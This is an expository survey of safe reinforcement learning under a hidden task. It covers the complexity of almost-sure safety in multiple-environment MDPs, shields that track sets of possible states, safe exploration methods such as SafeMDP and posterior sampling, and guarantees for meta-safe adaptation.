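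The loss also disappears if the agent can safely gather enough evidence before it has to choose. If the loose ground at the junction were solid, the robot could probe until one answer led by ten, and it would then be wrong less than once in a million times. Its safety value would be 1. Raskin and Sankur analyse a similar example in which an agent repeatedly samples an action whose results have different frequencies in two environments. The agent can reach its goal in both environments with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but never with certainty.

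*Revelations* (2024) proves that, under partial observation, if strategies can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to 1, some strategy makes it exactly 1. The same is not true of reaching a goal. With harmless probes, the robot at the junction can stay perfectly safe by probing forever and never taking a road, but a robot that has to get somewhere must accept a small remaining risk. A deadline makes the risk larger. If the robot has time for only five harmless probes before it must choose, the majority is right with probability 0.942, so the loss is 0.058.

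The loss is zero if the tasks differ only in reward, because the same policy is then safest in all of them. This was the case for the warehouse robot that did not know its delivery bay. It is also the case in both of Li and colleagues' test environments, where the simulated runner has the same speed limit in every task and only its target direction or speed changes.

Safe behavior can depend on the hidden task even when the unsafe states are the same in every task, because the dynamics can differ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) assumes that tasks share the same unsafe states for a robot that learns to hold back near hazards such as crevasses in a maze, but its definition of a task lets the dynamics vary. For example, the shelves in a warehouse stand in the same places whether the floor is wet or dry, but the speed at which a robot can safely approach them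 is different.

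## How hard it is to compute a strategy that is safe in every possible task

A common safe policy removes the danger of a hidden task, but someone has to find one or establish that none exists. How much computation this takes depends mainly on the number of possible tasks. The usual model is the multiple-environment Markov decision process, a finite set of environments with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities:

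$$M = (S, A, (\delta_e)_{e \in E}).$$

Each environment $e$ is one possible task, and $\delta_e(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ in that task. The agent sees its state but not $e$. Given a set $T$ of safe states, the question is whether a single policy $\pi$ (a "strategy" in this literature) satisfies

$$\Pr\nolimits_e^{\pi}(s_t \in T \text{ for all } t) = 1 \quad \text{for every } e \in E.$$

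Raskin and Sankur give the example of a medical guideline that has to work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) mention another use, in which several experts each supply a model of a system and the designer wants a policy that works whichever expert is right.

### Why the probabilities of the tasks drop out

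The condition above is "almost-sure" safety, meaning that a run stays in $T$ with probability one. Here it is equivalent to "sure" safety, which requires that no possible run ever leaves $T$, because any possible violation has a positive probability. Safety therefore depends only on which transitions have probability zero.

The same is true of the agent's belief in each task, so the agent only has to track the set $J$ of tasks that it has not yet ruled out. After it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, the new set is

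$$J' = \{\, e \in J : \delta_e(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \,\}.$$

This is Bayes' rule without the numbers, and the set can shrink but never grow.

Much useful evidence has no effect on this set. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* illustrates this with two decks of cards, from which the agent may repeatedly draw a card, look at it and shuffle it back in. The first is a standard deck with one card missing. Each card the agent sees can't be the missing one, so it eventually knows for certain which card is missing. The second is a standard deck with one card duplicated. Any card can turn up whichever one is duplicated, so no draw ever rules anything out, even though the duplicate will almost certainly stand out in time because it is drawn more often.

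### The algorithm on three tasks

A conveyor belt carries a robot towards three exits, A, B and C. One exit has no floor behind it, and each task is named after its faulty exit. The belt doesn't stop, so the robot cannot wait. It can take an exit at once, or ride past a warning lamp first and then take one. The lamp always shows red in task A, always shows green in task C, and is equally likely to show either colour in task B.

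The paper's algorithm begins with all three tasks and looks for revealing transitions, which are possible in some of the remaining tasks but not all. Seeing red when riding past the lamp is one, because it rules out task C, and seeing green is another, because it rules out task A. Taking exit A is also revealing, since the robot falls in task A and reaches solid floor in the other two.

For each revealing transition, the algorithm calls itself on the smaller set of tasks to check whether the robot can stay safe from the state it has reached. After red, tasks A and B remain. Exit A may lead to a fall, which would leave only task A, and a further call on that task returns that the robot is already unsafe. Exit B fails in the same way. Exit C leads to solid floor in both tasks, so the robot can stay safe after red. It can also stay safe after green, because exit A is safe in both tasks that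 remain in that case.

The algorithm then redirects each revealing transition to one of two artificial end states, "win" if the answer was yes and "lose" if it was no. It merges the three tasks into one ordinary MDP, in which a transition is possible if any task allows it. In this MDP, the algorithm repeatedly deletes every action that might lead to an unsafe or deleted state and every state with no actions left. At the start, each of the three exits might lead to "lose", but riding past the lamp leads only to "win". The start is therefore safe, and the policy is to ride past the lamp, then take exit C on red and exit A on green.

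Merging the tasks is harmless here because every transition that could distinguish them now ends in "win" or "lose", and the remaining transitions are possible in every task. Merging was a mistake earlier, when it meant averaging the tasks' probabilities.

The robot may never find out which exit is faulty. After red, the faulty exit could be A or B, and the robot is safe without knowing which. It only has to rule out tasks until the remaining ones share a safe action.

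The answer stays the same if the lamp shows red in task B 99% of the time instead of half the time, but it changes if the lamp has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing green in task A. Green then no longer rules out task A, so all three tasks remain possible and no exit is safe in all of them. The algorithm reports that no safe policy exists, although the policy above would still survive with probability at least 0.999 in every task. The algorithm therefore solves the wrong problem for a designer who can accept that risk.

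### What each additional task costs

With a single known task, computing the safe states takes time of order $|S|^2|A|$. With several tasks, the bound becomes

$$O\big(|S|^2 \cdot |A| \cdot 2^{|E|}\big).$$

The extra factor is the number of subsets of the tasks, since any subset might remain after some history. In the conveyor example, all seven non-empty subsets occur. Ten tasks give a factor of 1,024. If the bound were the exact number of steps, a computer performing a billion steps per second would need 0.01 seconds for one task with 1,000 states and 10 actions, about 10 seconds for ten such tasks, and about four months for thirty.

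The number of tasks in this formula can be smaller than it looks, because *The Value Problem* also proves that two tasks count as one if they allow exactly the same transitions, even if the probabilities differ. For example, if a hundred values of friction change only how likely a wheel is to slip, and slipping is possible at all of them, the algorithm needs to keep only one value. Not knowing the friction then doesn't affect whether safety can be guaranteed. If each value makes a different outcome impossible, the algorithm has to keep all hundred.

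Each nested call involves at least one task fewer than the call that made it, so the calls never go deeper than the number of tasks. A program can work through them one at a time and recompute results instead of storing them, which uses little memory but may take a very long time. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time.

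The finished policy can also be large. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct problems with $2n$ tasks, arranged in $n$ pairs, in which the agent first makes $n$ observations. Each observation rules out one task from a different pair, so $n$ tasks remain, and there are $2^n$ possible combinations of them. The agent then has $n$ attempts to name the true task, so it must name each remaining task once. Any successful policy has to distinguish all $2^n$ combinations, which is about a million for forty tasks. The result is stated for reaching a target, but it also holds for safety because these problems contain no loops and the agent succeeds exactly when it avoids the final trap. A running agent needs only one bit per task to record which ones remain, but the table of what to do in each case becomes enormous.

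### Why no fast general method is likely

There is good reason to doubt that any algorithm can avoid the factor of $2^{|E|}$. Van der Vegt and colleagues show how to turn certain logic puzzles into problems with a hidden task, so a fast method for solving these problems would also solve the puzzles quickly. Their proof concerns reaching a target. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) adapts it to safety by swapping the target and non-target states.

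A small puzzle shows how the translation works. There are two switches, $x$ and $y$. Chance sets $x$, and then the robot sets $y$. In the first task, the robot is unsafe if both switches are off, and in the second, it is unsafe if both are on. A robot that sees $x$ before it acts can set $y$ to the opposite position, and it is then safe in both tasks. This corresponds to the true statement

$$\forall x\, \exists y\; (x \lor y) \land (\neg x \lor \neg y).$$

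If the robot has to set its switch first, it needs a single $y$ that works for every $x$. No such $y$ exists, so no policy is safe in every task, although each task on its own has an easy safe policy.

Longer puzzles alternate many times between switches set by chance and switches set by the robot. Each bracketed clause becomes a task in which the robot is unsafe if that clause is false. Since the robot doesn't know which clause will apply, it has to make all of them true. It must also be safe with certainty, so it has to do this however chance sets the other switches. Deciding whether statements of this form are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

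The translation needs one task for every clause, so harder puzzles require more tasks. If the number of tasks stays fixed, $2^{|E|}$ is a constant and the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A robot that must distinguish a wet floor from a dry one has only two possible tasks, so it can handle a very large map. The difficulty comes from combinations of unknowns. If each of thirty shelves may or may not hold glass, there are $2^{30}$ possible tasks, about a billion, and the algorithm has to consider subsets of them.

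Fixing the number of tasks no longer guarantees an easy problem if the designer requires a given probability of safety in each task instead of certainty. Raskin and Sankur prove that this version is NP-hard even with only two tasks and no loops. NP-hardness also rules out a fast general method, unless a widely held conjecture is false. Requiring 99.9% safety instead of certainty allows more policies, but whether a policy qualifies then depends on the exact probabilities of events, which don't matter when safety must be certain.

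### Hard in the worst case, often manageable in practice

These hardness results concern the worst instances of each size. They are a reason not to expect a method that is fast on every input, but they do not show that typical instances are hard.

Van der Vegt and colleagues tested a program that explores only part of the space of states and remaining tasks. A policy that works for a set of tasks also works for every subset of it, so finding one such policy can settle many cases the program hasn't examined. The program also checks each task on its own first, because if no policy works from a state in one task, none works from that state for any set containing that task. In one test with 256 tasks and 14,641 states, it took 82.5 seconds and built a game of about 1.8 million states, which covered only a tiny fraction of the around $10^{77}$ subsets of those tasks.

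A much smaller family of tests was harder. With 20 tasks and 42 states, the program took 0.8 seconds to establish that no policy worked. With 24 tasks it took 8.3 seconds, and with 32 tasks and only 66 states it took 347.7 seconds. When the program explored the states in a different order, the time for 20 tasks rose from 0.8 to 173.8 seconds, and it ran out of memory on the two larger problems. All these tests required the agent to reach a target, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. They suggest that the number of tasks is a poor guide to difficulty. The researchers found that the number of states the program had to explore predicted its running time much better.

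Hardness also doesn't mean that an agent will cause harm. A designer can merge all the tasks into one model that includes every transition any of them allows, then look for a policy that is safe in that model. This method ignores everything the agent might learn, but it takes only polynomial time, and any policy it finds is safe in every task. For example, a warehouse robot that drives slowly enough for the wettest floor is safe in the merged model. The method fails for the robot on the conveyor, because that robot's safe policy depends on what it learns from the lamp. If the full computation is impractical for a problem like that, the designer can still keep the robot off the belt.

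### When the state is hidden as well

If the physical state is also hidden, for example because a forklift may be behind the shelves, the problem becomes a general POMDP. The agent has to track the set of states it might be in, and this set can grow again after it has shrunk. The argument for a limit on the depth of the nested calls no longer works, because it requires that a task, once ruled out, stays ruled out.

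| What the agent does not know | Complexity of deciding almost-sure safety |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Polynomial time |
| Which of a fixed number of tasks it faces | Polynomial time |
| Which of any number of tasks it faces | PSPACE-complete |
| Its state, in a general POMDP | EXPTIME-complete |

These are the entries for safety in Suilen's overview of known results. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for PSPACE this is strongly expected but unproven. Almost-sure reachability is in the same class as almost-sure safety in each row, although the results for POMDPs come from different proofs. The two models differ more sharply for other goals, such as eventually entering a good region and staying there forever with probability one. That problem is still PSPACE-complete when only the task is hidden,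 but it is undecidable for a general POMDP, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Raskin and Sankur's introduction lists even almost-sure safety among the undecidable problems for POMDPs. The more detailed results that Suilen collects contradict this and show that the problem is decidable in exponential time.

### Shields that track a set of possible states

A shield can use the same kind of set to keep an agent safe while it learns. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, keep a set $B$ of states in which the agent might be. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

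$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}.$$

In one of the test problems, the agent starts in one of four cells of a grid and moves one or two cells at a time, depending on whether it slips. It observes only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or in neither. If it moves right, the four possible cells become as many as eight, and observing "neither" then rules out any that are traps or the exit. The shield permits a move only if the agent can still avoid every trap afterwards, whichever of the possible cells it is in.

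A hidden task fits into this scheme if the designer makes one copy of the state space per task and hides which copy the agent is in. The shield needs only the graph of possible transitions, not their probabilities. But even an eight-by-eight version of the grid has 65 states and therefore about $4 \times 10^{19}$ possible sets of states.

Carr and colleagues reduce the computation by dividing the problem into parts, such as the four quadrants of the grid, and computing a separate shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block a step into a trap there. During a run, each shield checks only the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take an action only if all the shields permit it.

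The theorem states that no action permitted in this way can lead to an unsafe state, but the proof does not show that a permitted action always exists. Suppose the agent may be in either of two quadrants, and only "left" is safe in one and only "right" in the other. The two shields then have no permitted action in common, so the agent is in the same position as a robot with no action that is safe in every possible task.

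The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems: the grid with traps, a rover that has to recharge, an agent that flees from a faster robot, and an agent that tries to intercept one. The table gives some of the times it took to compute the shields. Any computation that took more than 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, counted as a failure.

| Problem and grid size | One shield for the whole problem | Separate shields |
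|---|---|---|
| Traps, 6 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Traps, 16 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Traps, 20 | failed | 1,605 s |
| Fleeing, 8 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Fleeing, 10 | failed | 1,609 s |
| Intercepting, 10 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercepting, 16 | failed | 4,601 s |

Separate shields save time on all but the smallest problems and make some larger ones feasible. The paper claims that they can handle problems two orders of magnitude larger than a single shield can, but the sizes it lists support a smaller figure. In the interception problem, the largest model with a single shield has 9,690 states and the largest with separate shields has 49,235, about five times as many. The gains in the other problems with listed sizes are smaller. The gain may be bigger for the largest fleeing problem, but the paper doesn't give its size.

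Without a shield, the learning agents committed an average of 3,153 violations during training and another 1,023 afterwards, but they committed none with either kind of shield. Shielded agents also reached their goals more often, because they survived long enough to find them. After training, 95% of runs succeeded with either kind of shield, compared with 40% without one. Separate shields slowed learning somewhat in the smaller problems, and the success rate during training was 75% with them, compared with 90% with a single shield.

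Carr and colleagues warn that a shielded agent may violate the constraint if the real system can make a transition that is missing from the shield's transition graph. This could not happen in their experiments because the shield and the simulator used the same model. When the task is hidden, the graph must contain the transitions of every task that might be the true one.

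## What an agent must know beforehand to explore one unknown environment safely

An agent that will only ever work in one environment can still face a hidden task, because the danger comes from what the agent doesn't know, regardless of how many environments exist. Suppose a company buys a robot for a single warehouse where nobody has measured the friction of the floor. The robot has to allow for every friction coefficient consistent with its observations, and it updates its belief over them exactly as if it were working out which of many warehouses it was in.

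Safe exploration research studies how an agent can learn about a single unknown environment without doing damage. The designer rarely has a short list of candidate environments, so the methods rely on other prior knowledge. The strength of each method's safety guarantee depends on that knowledge.

### Being able to return home

Most exploration algorithms assume that every state is reachable from every other, a property called ergodicity. Any mistake can then be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel object that physical systems rarely have this property, since a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back. They define safety as keeping the way home open with a set probability $\delta$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a single return policy $\pi_r$ for which

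$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_P\big(\text{reach } s_0 \mid \text{follow } \pi_o \text{ until time } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the belief over transition functions $P$, $s_0$ is the home state and $T$ is a random time at which an operator recalls the agent.

The definition applies to whole policies because a list of permitted actions would not limit how often the agent takes each one. Suppose an action destroys the robot with probability 0.01 each time. At $\delta = 0.95$, the robot may take it five times, which leaves a 95.1% chance of survival, but not six times, which leaves 94.1%.

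Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard. The proof by Moldovan and Abbeel in effect describes a building where a robot must pass through several rows of three doors to get home. Each door is labeled with a statement such as "$x$" or "not $x$". It lets the robot through if the statement is true and traps it otherwise. The robot doesn't know which statements are true, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when it can pick one door per row without relying on both "$x$" and "not $x$". Deciding whether it can do so is 3SAT, a standard problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. Strictly, the proof shows only that it is hard to check whether a given trip is safe. The theorem is worded as being about whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists, but in this construction one always does, because the robot could stay at home.

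### A stricter condition that is easy to check

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They return to the averaged model, which can make an unsafe policy look safe, and correct it with a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of $P$ under the belief. The penalty is zero when the agent knows what an action does and negative otherwise. They prove that the averaged model with this penalty never overestimates the probability of return.

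Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the escape door from the earlier example always opens, and a 0.2 probability that it never does. The true chance of getting out is 0.8. The averaged model puts it at 1, because it treats each push as working 80% of the time, so the robot can keep pushing until the door opens. The penalty is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$ per push, and escape takes 1.25 pushes on average in that model, so the corrected estimate is $1 - 1.25 \times 0.32 = 0.6$. This estimate is cautious, but it doubles the estimated risk of failure from the true 0.2 to 0.4. If the robot required at least a $\delta = 0.7$ chance of getting out, it would wrongly refuse to go through. The researchers found the same factor of two in their grid experiments.

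The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the best corrected estimate. It then solves a CMDP to find the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the safety condition. Both problems can be solved with linear programming. After every step, the agent updates its belief and repeats the computation.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table gives the results after 15,000 steps. Information is measured as the reduction in the entropy of the rover's height map.

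| Required probability of return | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly, even with a required probability of 0.98. The rover learned more when it accepted more risk, as long as it didn't ignore risk altogether, though this result comes from a single stretch of terrain. A required probability of 1 was impossible because the rover was never completely certain of the heights.

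The rover also started with a prior from orbital height measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and its sensors measured heights at a distance. It could therefore learn about a slope without driving onto it, whereas the robot at the junction had to risk driving onto the loose ground to learn about it.

### Expanding a region known to be safe

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes different assumptions. In its algorithm, SafeMDP, the agent knows exactly where each action leads but doesn't know each state's safety value $r(s)$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. The agent starts in a set of states it knows to be safe, and it knows that $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

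The agent may enter a new state $s$ only if three conditions hold. First, $s$ must be certified, meaning that $r(s') - L\,d(s,s') > h$ for some state $s'$ in the current safe set, where $d$ is the distance between the two states. Second, the agent must be able to reach $s$ in one move from the safe set. Third, it must be able to return from $s$ to that set without leaving certified states.

For example, suppose a robot explores an old building whose floor may collapse under it. The building has six cells on two levels:

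| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper level | A | B | C |
| Lower level | D | E | F |

The robot can move sideways on either level and drop from any upper cell to the one below, but it can climb back only by a ramp from F to C. Let $r$ be the floor's spare strength, with $h = 0$ and $L = 3$ per cell. The robot starts in A and measures $r$ without error in each cell it reaches.

| Step | New measurement | Certified cells | Cells the robot may enter |
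|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 5 | A, B, D | A, B |
| 2 | B = 4 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C |
| 3 | C = 4 | All six | All six |

In step 1, the strength of A guarantees at least $5 - 3 = 2$ in B and D, which is enough to hold the robot's weight. The robot may enter B but not D, because it would have no certified way back up. In step 2, the measurement in B certifies C and E. The lower level is still off limits because the only way out leads through F, which could be too weak. In step 3, the measurement in C certifies F, so the robot can drop into D and return through E, F and C.

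If C had measured 2 instead of 4, exploration would have stopped after A, B and C, even if every floor below were sound. An error in $L$ is more serious. If the strength can actually change by 6 per cell, B's strength may be as low as −1, and the robot may fall through on its first move.

Because real measurements contain noise, SafeMDP models $r$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives each state a predicted value and a confidence interval. It uses the lower ends of these intervals to certify states as safe. It measures only safe states whose measurement might enlarge the region, each time taking the shortest safe path to the one with the widest interval.

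Under these assumptions, Turchetta and colleagues prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With the same probability, it also finds every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen measurement accuracy, after finitely many measurements.

They then simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, using 1 metre cells instead of the 20 metre cells in the earlier study. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements without an unsafe action. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return safely soon reached a state with no safe path onward, and one that ignored the safety threshold drove over the edge of the crater. These runs are only indirect evidence for the theorem, because they tuned the model to the terrain and used narrower confidence intervals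 than the proof requires. The narrower intervals control the risk at each step but not over the whole run, as in the work of Moldovan and Abbeel.

Later work applies safe exploration to much larger problems, but with weaker guarantees. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) trains simulated robots that navigate from camera images. The method learns several models of the environment and looks for a policy that meets the cost limit under the worst of them, in effect a common safe policy for the tasks those models represent. On three navigation tasks, it kept the average cost within the limit throughout training, whereas CPO and an earlier model-based method took about 1.5 million steps to bring the cost within the limit. A guarantee would require a safe initial policy, smooth dynamics and a set of models that includes the true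 one. As and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to verify in practice. They also note that Gaussian-process methods have tuned controllers on real four-legged robots, but only for policies with few parameters.

### Knowing that a safe policy exists

All these guarantees require the agent to start from something it knows to be safe. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) requires less. Its agent works in episodes of $H$ steps, always from the same starting state, and knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. The paper assumes that every environment the agent considers possible has some policy with an expected cost of at most $c_0$ per episode, where $c_0$ is below the limit $\tau$. The agent must know $c_0$ but not the policy.

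At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model at random from its belief. It computes the policy that would be best if this model were true, counting each unit of cost as a penalty. It then follows the policy to the end of the episode and updates its belief. Afterwards, it adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ that sets the penalty:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \hat V_c(\pi_k) + \epsilon_k - \tau\big),$$

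where $\hat V_c(\pi_k)$ is the policy's expected cost in the sampled model. The term $\epsilon_k$ tightens the limit and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the agent is most cautious when it knows least. But $\lambda$ starts at zero, which means that the first policy ignores the cost altogether.

The main result is "bounded violation": the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_c(\pi_k) - \tau\big)\Big],$$

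where $V_c(\pi_k)$ is the policy's expected cost in the true environment, stays below a constant however many episodes $K$ the agent runs. This permits more than the name suggests. An episode below the limit cancels one above it, so with a limit of 5, a thousand episodes that cost 10 each and a thousand that cost nothing add up to zero violation. The expectation also averages over the possible environments, so violations in a rare one have little effect on it.

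The constant can be enormous as well. The proof sets aside the first

$$\frac{80\,H^3|S|^2|A|}{(\tau - c_0)^2}$$

episodes, during which the tightened problem may have no solution. Kalagarla and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated streaming service that may use a fast connection in only 5 of every 10 steps on average. This problem has 11 states and 2 actions, with $c_0 = 1$, and the formula gives about 1.2 million episodes. The experiment lasted 400,000. The leading term of the bound is about 6 million, while an agent that always used the fast connection would have accumulated only 2 million. The theorem therefore ruled out nothing in this experiment.

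The algorithm performed far better than that. Only a few early policies exceeded the limit, even with the tightening reduced to a twentieth of its theoretical size. The algorithm was compared with DOPE, an earlier one that starts from a known safe policy and guarantees, with high probability, no violations. DOPE relied on that policy for so long that its reward remained much lower. A streaming service can reasonably accept a few bad episodes in exchange for faster learning.

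The robot at the junction could not make that trade. Each possible task has a safe road, so the assumption holds with $c_0 = 0$. But in its first episode, the robot would choose a road without regard to the cost and might be destroyed. A crash would show which road was safe, but this would help in later episodes only if someone replaced the robot.

### Learning from a short memory

Apart from the robots that navigate from camera images, the agents described so far can see the state they are in. When an agent can't, the best policy may depend on its entire history of actions and observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, keep only a window containing the last $l$ actions and $l + 1$ observations. They treat each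 possible window as a state of an ordinary CMDP and solve that CMDP with a Lagrangian method.

This works if old observations lose their relevance. The researchers assume that whenever two agents with different histories take the same action and observe the same thing, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by a fixed factor:

$$\|b' - \tilde b'\| \le (1-\kappa)\,\|b - \tilde b\|, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

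Here $b$ and $\tilde b$ are the two beliefs about the current state before the observation, $b'$ and $\tilde b'$ are the beliefs after it, and the distance is half the sum of the differences in probability. This property is called filter stability. It implies that the expected cost of a window-based policy in the CMDP differs from its true cost by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

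A designer can compensate by lowering the cost limit by $\delta(l)$, as long as some policy's cost is more than $2\delta(l)$ below the original limit.

The error shrinks quickly as the window gets longer, but it may be very large for short windows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value used in the experiments, no policy can have a total cost above 10. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, the bound for a window of four actions would be 12.5, which is uninformative because it exceeds that maximum. The window would need eleven actions to bring the bound below 0.1. The test problem has 5 observations and 4 actions, so there are about $10^{15}$ windows of that length.

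Zaccaria and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess cost after a finite number of training rounds. To their knowledge, these are the first such bounds for learning under partial observability. The bounds apply to the average over all policies tried during training, so an individual policy, including the last one, may exceed the cost limit. In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid, with windows of up to four actions, both errors approached zero as training continued, and longer windows brought them closer. The simulations mostly left the cost limit unchanged because the researchers did not assume $\kappa$ was known.

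### Why a fixed task should not be forgotten

A hidden task fits into this framework as a part of the hidden state that never changes, but it generally violates the filter stability assumption. If the warehouse robot rolls at a steady speed, it learns nothing about the floor, so two such robots that start with different beliefs about the floor will disagree just as much after a thousand steps. This would require $\kappa = 0$.

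Informative observations can even widen the gap between two beliefs. Suppose one robot has not braked yet and believes "wet" with probability 0.1, while another's belief has fallen to 0.055 after braking once without slipping. Both now brake and slip. With the likelihoods used earlier for slipping, their beliefs rise to 0.53 and 0.37, so the gap grows from about 0.045 to 0.16.

*Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) shows that the filter is stable if the hidden state mixes fast enough relative to what the observations reveal. It measures mixing with the Dobrushin coefficient, which for two hidden states is the sum of the smaller entry in each column of the transition matrix. A forklift that stays in its aisle with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves to the only other aisle has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which gives 0.6. A task that never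 changes has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives 0. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) also relies on filter stability to show that the error of short windows shrinks exponentially, so it doesn't help with a fixed task either.

A fixed task can still have a stable filter in a looser sense. McDonald and Yüksel call a filter stable if a belief that starts from a wrong prior converges to the correct belief as measurements accumulate. This happens if the robot keeps braking and remembers every result. A window discards older results, and the method of Zaccaria and colleagues computes the belief from only the original prior and the window's contents.

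A short memory does less harm when the robot can get the evidence again. At the junction, it can always take another look. If it remembers only its last two views and takes a road when they agree, it survives with probability 0.869, compared with 0.894 for the best policy with a full memory. Now suppose a perfectly reliable sign 20 steps before the junction shows which road is safe. A robot with a full memory is certain to survive. A robot with a ten-step window has forgotten the sign by the time it arrives, so it again considers both roads equally likely to be safe. Its survival probability is then at most 0.894, or 0.5 if it cannot probe.

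A window is therefore a poor choice when the task never changes and observations rarely reveal it. The robot should carry its belief about the task forward and use a window, if at all, only for things that move, such as the forklift.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Turchetta and colleagues call it "an impossible task" to keep every visited state safe without any prior knowledge of the safety value. For example, an agent might have to take action $a$ or action $b$ immediately, where $a$ is fatal and $b$ is harmless in one possible environment, and the reverse is true in another. The learning algorithm has observed nothing yet, so it chooses $a$ with the same probability $q$ in both environments. The probability of a fatal accident is then $q$ in the first and $1 - q$ in the second, so it is at least 0.5 in one of them.

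This applies to every algorithm, however much computing power it has, and the risk grows with the number of actions. If there are ten actions and ten environments, and each environment has only one safe action, different from that of the others, then every algorithm has at least a 90% chance of a fatal accident when placed in at least one of those environments.

A safe starting state gives the agent an action, such as staying put, that is harmless in both environments. The agent can then avoid accidents forever, but to explore, it must still choose between $a$ and $b$. Smoothness helps with this choice. If the agent measures a large safety margin where it stands and knows how fast the margin can fall, it can rule out the environments in which the next step is fatal. A sensor that works at a distance, like the rover's, has a similar effect.

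An agent that knows only that a safe policy exists cannot tell which first action is safe, because a safe policy exists in both environments. This is why Kalagarla and colleagues can bound only a sum over many episodes. Zaccaria and colleagues also assume only that a policy with low enough cost exists, and their guarantee bounds only an average. DOPE has a stronger guarantee because it is given a specific safe policy.

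The designer has to get this knowledge from somewhere, such as measurements, physics or training on many related tasks to find a policy that is safe in all of them. The agent often can't check the knowledge without taking the risk it was meant to avoid. If the robot in the old building has been given too small a value for $L$, it may discover the error only when the floor gives way.

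## What guarantees of safe adaptation assume about a family of tasks

An agent can gain the prior knowledge that safe exploration requires by training on many related tasks. In a simulator, for example, a designer can let thousands of virtual robots crash on many kinds of floor before running a real one. Since 2023, several papers have proved guarantees for agents that train this way and then adapt to a new task. The guarantees differ in when safety holds and in what the agent must know about the new task.

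These guarantees all use the CMDP constraint, so a policy is "safe" if its expected total cost stays within a limit. They also assume the agent gets many episodes in the same test task, so it can run a policy for a while, use the results to choose another, and repeat. A warehouse robot, for example, would work many shifts on the same unmeasured floor and change how it drives between shifts, whereas the robot at the junction had only one run.

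### From an average over tasks to every step of adaptation

In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Khattar, Ding and colleagues consider an agent that faces a sequence of tasks. In each task, the agent starts from a policy supplied by a meta-learner and improves it with an ordinary safe learning algorithm. The meta-learner then adjusts the starting policy for the next task, without needing a description of that task. It does need an approximately optimal policy from each finished task, and an estimate from recorded trajectories of how often that policy visits each state.

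Khattar and colleagues bound the average lost reward and the average constraint violation across tasks. The bounds are tighter when the tasks resemble each other, because one starting policy then suits them all. However, a bound on an average doesn't guarantee that the robot will be safe in a particular warehouse.

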